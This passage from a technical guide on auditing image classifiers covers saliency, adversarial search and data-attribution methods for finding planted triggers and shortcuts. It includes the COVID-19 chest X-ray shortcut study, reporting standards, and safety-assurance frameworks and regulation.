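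Casper and colleagues first tested saliency methods on an easy task. They applied 16 methods to 100 pictures that contained a patch, on two networks, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about either network. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Five of the other 15 methods did better than the baseline on average, but only modestly. Occlusion suits a compact patch of 64 by 64 pixels, but Casper and colleagues warn that it is known to struggle with very small features, large features and sets of several features. Pixel-by-pixel correlation is also a strict measure, since a map that marked only the outline of the patch would score poorly although a person might well notice it.

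A saliency map can only highlight what is in the picture, so saliency methods need an example of the trigger. The other methods in the study construct one, using a targeted adversarial search without the usual limit on the size of the change. They search for something that people can recognise.

The most successful method, robust feature-level adversaries, uses an image generator, a network that produces natural-looking pictures. The search pastes a generated patch into many pictures and computes how the target class's score depends on the generator's inner activations. It then adjusts those activations to raise the score and repeats. Random transformations during the search favour patches that still work after small changes. The team also tried retraining the generator, which yields many different patches. Another method, SNAFUE, compares generated patches with 265,457 natural ones. It selects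 the 300 natural patches whose activations in the classifier are most similar to those of the generated patches, tests them and keeps the ten that work best.

For each trigger, 100 people saw ten pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages below combine the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
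|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Picture that most activates the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Ordinary adversarial patch, built from pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| TABOR, an earlier trigger-detection method | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
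| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Three of the nine methods visualise units in other ways, and these three averaged 12% to 24%. Using all nine together gave the best average, but its lead over the best single method is not statistically significant.

The averages hide large differences between similar methods. For the fork, 98% of people chose correctly after seeing feature-level adversaries made by adjusting activations, but only 1% did after seeing those from the retrained generator. That is far worse than guessing, so the generator's pictures must have led people to a wrong option. A tester who runs one such search and sees a convincing object should therefore paste real examples of that object into new pictures and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

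Casper, Yun and colleagues followed up with *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which invited others to beat these scores and to find four more object triggers that the team had kept secret. An improved generator method set a new record. Both that method and one called TextCAVs identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. TextCAVs is a form of concept activation in which the tester describes each concept in words, and so can test a long list without collecting pictures. This reduces the need to suspect the right concept in advance.

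Both winners had help that an ordinary tester may lack, because they compared the faulty network with a clean one. The styles remained elusive.

### Saliency maps for training pictures

Tailor and colleagues tested data attribution with planted triggers too. They took 50 CIFAR-10 training pictures from each of the ten classes, put a small black-and-white grid specific to that class in the corner, and changed the labels to the next class. For a test picture with a grid, a good method should return the altered training pictures that made the network respond to it. The team's own method did so almost perfectly, while methods based on influence functions did poorly. The task may favour methods that score groups of pictures, because removing one of the 50 with the same grid leaves 49 that produce the same response.

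After retrieving the right pictures, the tester still has to work out what they have in common. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine data attribution with a saliency map to address this.

1. For the test picture and each training picture, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights.
2. Score each training picture by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test picture's. A high score means that a training step on one would also lower the loss on the other.
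3. Take a high-scoring training picture and compute how fast its score changes with each of its own pixels.
4. Average the result over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, and draw it as a map.

Koh and Liang had computed a similar derivative to alter training pictures in an attack. Bacha and George use theirs as an explanation.

Researchers added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. On one of these pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. This didn't reveal the cause, because the mistake came from the missing square and Grad-CAM can only highlight what is in the picture. The most influential training pictures were sheep with the square, and the combined map highlighted the square.

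This is a single example, but a second experiment gave a similar result. Bacha and George added a patch to a growing share of the dog images in a set of dog, ship and car images. As the share rose, the network misclassified more patched ships as dogs, and more of the combined map's strongest pixels fell on the patch.

They also checked whether the highlighted pixels matter for learning. In 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures from CIFAR-10, they kept the top 20% of the training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value and took one training step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. A step on the complete picture lowered it by 0.218, so the highlighted pixels are useful but don't account for the whole effect.

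The combination has the weaknesses of both its parts. When Bacha and George used influence functions instead of the cosine, the top pictures were often outliers with little visible connection to the test picture. The choice of saliency method also matters. In the toy classifier, a class A training picture z contributes x · z/100 to the score of a test picture x. For the grey test picture, the gradient of this contribution is 0.005 at every pixel of z, so a plain gradient map of a stamped training picture is flat. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes the stamp stand out against the black pixels.

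### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted triggers are probably easier to find than most natural faults. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the classifier's answer. Participants in their study also chose from eight options, while a real tester has no such list. But they caution that failing their test isn't necessarily strong evidence against a method, since 12 triggers cover only a few kinds of fault.

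Planted features also tend to be visually conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that saliency maps highlight what stands out in a picture more than what is informative for the task. Artificial lesions pasted into medical scans may therefore make a method look better than it is. This would also explain why the maps of clean networks highlighted the hospital tag.

Some faults have no location in the image for an attribution method to highlight. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that these methods can miss a network's sensitivity to geometric transformations. All the faults planted in these networks entered through the training data, so the experiments provide little evidence about errors that arise by chance in one training run. Searches for small perturbations find those errors easily.

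### Which method finds which fault

The table combines these experiments with the small constructions and with results from earlier sections. Several entries rest on a single study.

| Fault | Search for adversarial perturbations | Sensitivity analysis | Training-data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drops steeply a short distance from the picture | Finds it, if the gradients are informative | The gradient misses it; larger changes may show it | Misses it |
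| Error specific to one training run | Finds it | Seldom shows it | Misses it |
| Reliance on a mark that is in the picture | Small changes do not identify it; searches for recognisable patches often do | Maps highlight it, but in clean networks too; adding or removing the mark is a direct test | Ranks marked pictures high, though perhaps only because of their class |
| Reliance on a mark that is missing from the picture | A search for recognisable patches may reconstruct it | A map of the picture cannot show it | A map of an influential training picture can show it |
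| Reliance on a blur or style | Searches for recognisable features mostly failed on styles | Maps and concept scores did poorly on blur | Ranking returned more blurred pictures when the test picture was blurred |
| Behaviour that depends on a few training pictures | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, if the estimates are accurate |
| Wrong labels in the training set | Does not identify them | Does not identify them | Ranking finds many of them |
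| Sensitivity to rotation or shifting | Finds it only if the search includes such changes | Maps can miss it; rotating the picture is a direct test | An audit can show that the training set lacks such pictures |
| Ignoring a change that alters the correct label | Counts it as a pass | Making the change is a direct test | An audit may show that the training set lacks such cases |

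## Combining the evidence about one component

Each method misses some of the faults in the table above, so a thorough test of a classifier combines the methods. Their order matters because the results of one often determine what to look for with the next.

### An order of work

1. State the claim to test. A usable claim names the pictures it covers, the performance it promises and the changes that should not affect the answer. "The classifier detects COVID-19" is too vague to fail any test. A tester who writes the claim down first cannot later pick whichever budget or test set the classifier happens to pass.
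2. Audit the data. This needs no access to the model. It can reveal duplicates or shared sources that make the test accuracy meaningless, and it produces a list of suspect features.
3. Use sensitivity analysis to form hypotheses. Maps of many pictures can point to features that nobody thought to count, but they are too unreliable to settle anything.
4. Change each suspected feature directly, leave the rest of the picture alone, and compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere.
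5. Search for adversarial perturbations. The search needs no hypothesis, so it can find failures that nobody suspected.
6. Trace the failures to the training data. Data attribution starts from particular answers, so it has to wait until the tester has some wrong ones to explain.
7. Repair the data or the training, retrain with several random seeds, and repeat every test. A network that can no longer use one spurious feature may turn to another, and adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy. Some test pictures should stay unused until this round, because the tester has by now fitted the repairs to the others.

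A tester without the training data has to skip the audit and the tracing, and the report should say so.

### COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested the claim that such networks recognise the disease and so will work at other hospitals. They trained similar networks and investigated what those networks relied on. Earlier teams had released instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks, and the same instructions can produce many different networks. DeGrave and colleagues therefore audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published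 the study in 2021, but the figures here come from the preprint.

The team built each of its two training datasets by combining a repository without COVID-19 cases with one made up mostly or entirely of them, which was already a warning sign.

| | Dataset I: ChestX-ray14 | Dataset I: GitHub-COVID | Dataset II: PadChest | Dataset II: BIMCV-COVID-19+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
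| With COVID-19 | 0 | 312 | 0 | 1,596 |
| Taken from front to back | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Dataset I imitates the data earlier teams used. ChestX-ray14 comes from one US hospital, and GitHub-COVID collects pictures from journal articles and websites. The team expected Dataset II to be fairer because both of its repositories come from the same region of Spain.

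The usual measure for such classifiers is the AUC, the probability that a random positive picture gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Based on the counts in the table, a program that recognised only each picture's repository would have an AUC of 0.9996 on Dataset I and 1 on Dataset II. A tester can calculate this before training anything. A high AUC on pictures from the same sources is therefore no evidence that a network recognises the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a milder case, in which ranking X-rays only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

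The other rows suggest further shortcuts. In Dataset II, the front-to-back view alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers a way to check for properties that are harder to count by hand. A "detective" network learns to recognise one property, such as sharpness, and the tester checks whether its output separates the positive pictures from the negative ones. The method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It can find only the properties that someone has trained a detective to recognise.

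DeGrave and colleagues next ran external tests, which use pictures from sources that supplied no training data. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II had 0.995 on their own dataset and 0.70 on Dataset I. The drop roughly halved the networks' advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), from 0.492 to 0.26 for those trained on Dataset I, although the Allen School (2021), the team's university department, described it as a halving of accuracy.

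The drop could have had other causes. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler ones did not generalise better. The labels might also have meant different things, because X-rays in journal articles tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The team therefore counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on Dataset II then had AUCs of 0.973 on their own data and 0.74 on external data, so most of the gap remained.

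Saliency maps suggested more specific hypotheses. The team used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here training pictures without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. Janizek warns that a classifier can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

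The team also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative pictures look positive and one to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, but they often changed the side markers and borders too. They were trained on the data without using the classifiers, so their changes alone show how the repositories differ. The classifiers reliably gave the altered pictures the opposite label, so something the generators changed affected their output. Because the lungs and markers changed together, this result does not show which change was responsible.

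To isolate the markers' effect, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative picture. The positive picture's marker raised the negative picture's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to just under 50%. The negative picture's marker lowered the positive picture's probability only to about 99%, although the underlying score fell by more than a third. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four raised the negative picture's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive picture's score more than the marker did. In another negative picture, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive pictures, raised the score substantially but left the probability below 1%.

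These figures come from individual pictures. They are strong evidence that the networks can respond to a marker, but estimating how many diagnoses depend on a marker would require repeating the swap on several hundred pictures.

External tests can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray, and these still had AUCs of at least 0.949 on external data, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either shortcut there too. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance comes from signs of the disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. Based on the counts in the table, predicting COVID-19 from sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.54 on Dataset II, so sex can explain little of the external result. A shortcut can also lower external performance. The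 network in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) had an AUC of 0.997 on familiar sources and 0.38 on new ones, which is worse than guessing. An external AUC can therefore overstate or understate what a network has learned about the disease.

The preprint reports none of the last three steps in the order of work:

- DeGrave and colleagues did not search for small adversarial perturbations. The generated pictures are no substitute, because nothing limits the size of their changes.
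- They did not use data attribution. It would have been hard to interpret, because removing GitHub-COVID from Dataset I also removes every positive picture.
- They did not retrain on repaired data. They could have painted over the markers in all the training pictures, retrained, and checked whether the external AUC rose.

Painting over the markers would still leave the other differences between the repositories. Methods that train a network to ignore a picture's source cannot help either, because in this data ignoring the source would mean ignoring the diagnosis. DeGrave and Janizek instead recommend new data in which every hospital supplies both positive and negative pictures.

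*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) suggests what such data can achieve. It trained a network on one health system's X-rays, with positive and negative cases from the same hospitals and period. The AUC was 0.82 on later X-rays from the same system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external collections. The internal AUC was well below 0.992, but it was a much better guide to performance elsewhere. At the chosen threshold, the network detected only about half of the positive cases.

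### When results conflict

Some results that seem to conflict are compatible. For example, a classifier can have high robust accuracy and still depend on a side marker, because swapping the marker changes some pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budget.

When two results really conflict, the tester should give an observed change in the output more weight than an estimate of it. If a map highlights a marker but removing the marker from several hundred pictures hardly changes the scores, the tester should trust the scores over the map. If a gradient search finds no adversarial perturbation but a random search does, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If attribution traces a fault to certain training pictures but the fault remains after retraining without them, new networks can learn it without those pictures.

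The result of directly editing an image region should outweigh a sensitivity map only if the effect persists when the region is filled in differently and is larger than the effect of editing random patches of the same size.

Earlier research had found that saliency maps of medical classifiers often failed to highlight the disease. Either the maps were wrong or the classifiers ignored the disease. To find out which, DeGrave and colleagues took 100 pictures that a network had classified as negative for COVID-19 and replaced the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest with those of the average positive picture. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than replacing random pixels did, so the maps located pixels that mattered to this network. Replacing random patches would have been a stricter control, because highlighted pixels tend to lie together and scattered replacements leave most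 shapes visible.

If a search finds a perturbation that a certificate rules out, there is a mistake somewhere. The tester should check that both used the same norm and budget, and that the search attacked the smoothed classifier if that is what the certificate covers. If networks trained with different random seeds give different results, the report should give the range of results instead of the best run.

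### What a report must state

A reader can judge the results only if the report gives these details:

- The claim, the exact version of the model, and any processing of the picture before it reaches the model.
- The norm and the budget, with the range of pixel values.
- The search: its loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, any adaptation to a defence, and the searches that failed.
- For sensitivity analysis, the output measured, the baseline or fill, the size of the regions, and how the tester chose the pictures.
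- For data attribution, the behaviour explained, the method, and whether retraining confirmed the estimate.
- The comparison: accuracy on unaltered pictures, the effect of control changes, and the result for an ordinary network of the same design.
- The number of training runs, the spread of their results, and what varied between them.
- The steps that the tester skipped, and why.

The effect of a repair has to be judged against the spread between training runs. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average external AUC of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over repeated runs, which also used different random splits of the data. If a repair raises the average to 0.80, and there are five runs before and five after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.025, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs each, the standard error is about 0.013, and the gain is convincing.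 Comparing one run before with one run after provides almost no evidence about an improvement of this size.

### When a wrong answer endangers the system

A classifier's mistake does no harm if the rest of the system can tolerate it. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, therefore want adversarial searches to favour changes that could occur in the world, such as moving a car or dimming the light. They also want testers to look for errors that make the whole system break a stated requirement. They still consider arbitrary pixel changes relevant to security.

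Their example is an automatic braking system that must keep a car at least 2 metres from any obstacle. The analysis works as follows.

1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and find the situations in which the car keeps its distance.
2. Assume that the classifier is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Look for misclassified pictures in the situations that are safe only if the classifier is right.
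4. Check whether each error found can lead the whole system to break the requirement.

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the test lasts three seconds. Stopping takes 25 metres, so even a perfect classifier is too late if the obstacle starts less than 27 metres away. Without braking, the car covers 60 metres, so an obstacle that starts 62 metres away or more poses no danger during the test. The classifier's answers affect the outcome only if the obstacle starts between these two distances.

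Dreossi and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on synthetic pictures, varying the brightness and the position of another car. The network misclassified one car that was too far away to be a hazard. It also misclassified a car that was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough for the error to cause a violation. The conclusions depend on how well the simulated pictures and the model of the car match reality.

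The consequences of an X-ray classifier's errors also depend on whether and how hospitals use it. DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used the COVID-19 networks clinically, because they mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Guidance, standards and law

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) also starts from the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a detector of stop signs. Developers use AMLAS to build a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough in a particular system and environment. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data,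 training, verification and deployment. Developers who find a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

In the example, the car must obey stop signs. From this, Paterson and colleagues derive requirements for the detector:

- It must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
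- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The detector must reach a mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, of at least 0.90, and must keep it in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.

Translating the three original requirements into a threshold can lose information. A detector could average 0.90 over many signs and still miss one unusual kind in every frame. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to justify the claim that the threshold satisfies all three requirements. The listed variations are natural, so a developer who expects attackers would have to add adversarial perturbations.

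The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods for proving robustness. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, although ISO lists the voting on it as closed. If robustness were the only thing tested, a classifier that relies on a hospital's side markers could pass.

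Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article does not set a perturbation norm or budget, or a minimum robust accuracy.

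These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An X-ray classifier in a medical device would normally fall under the later date. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply. Providers who follow them will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding obligations.
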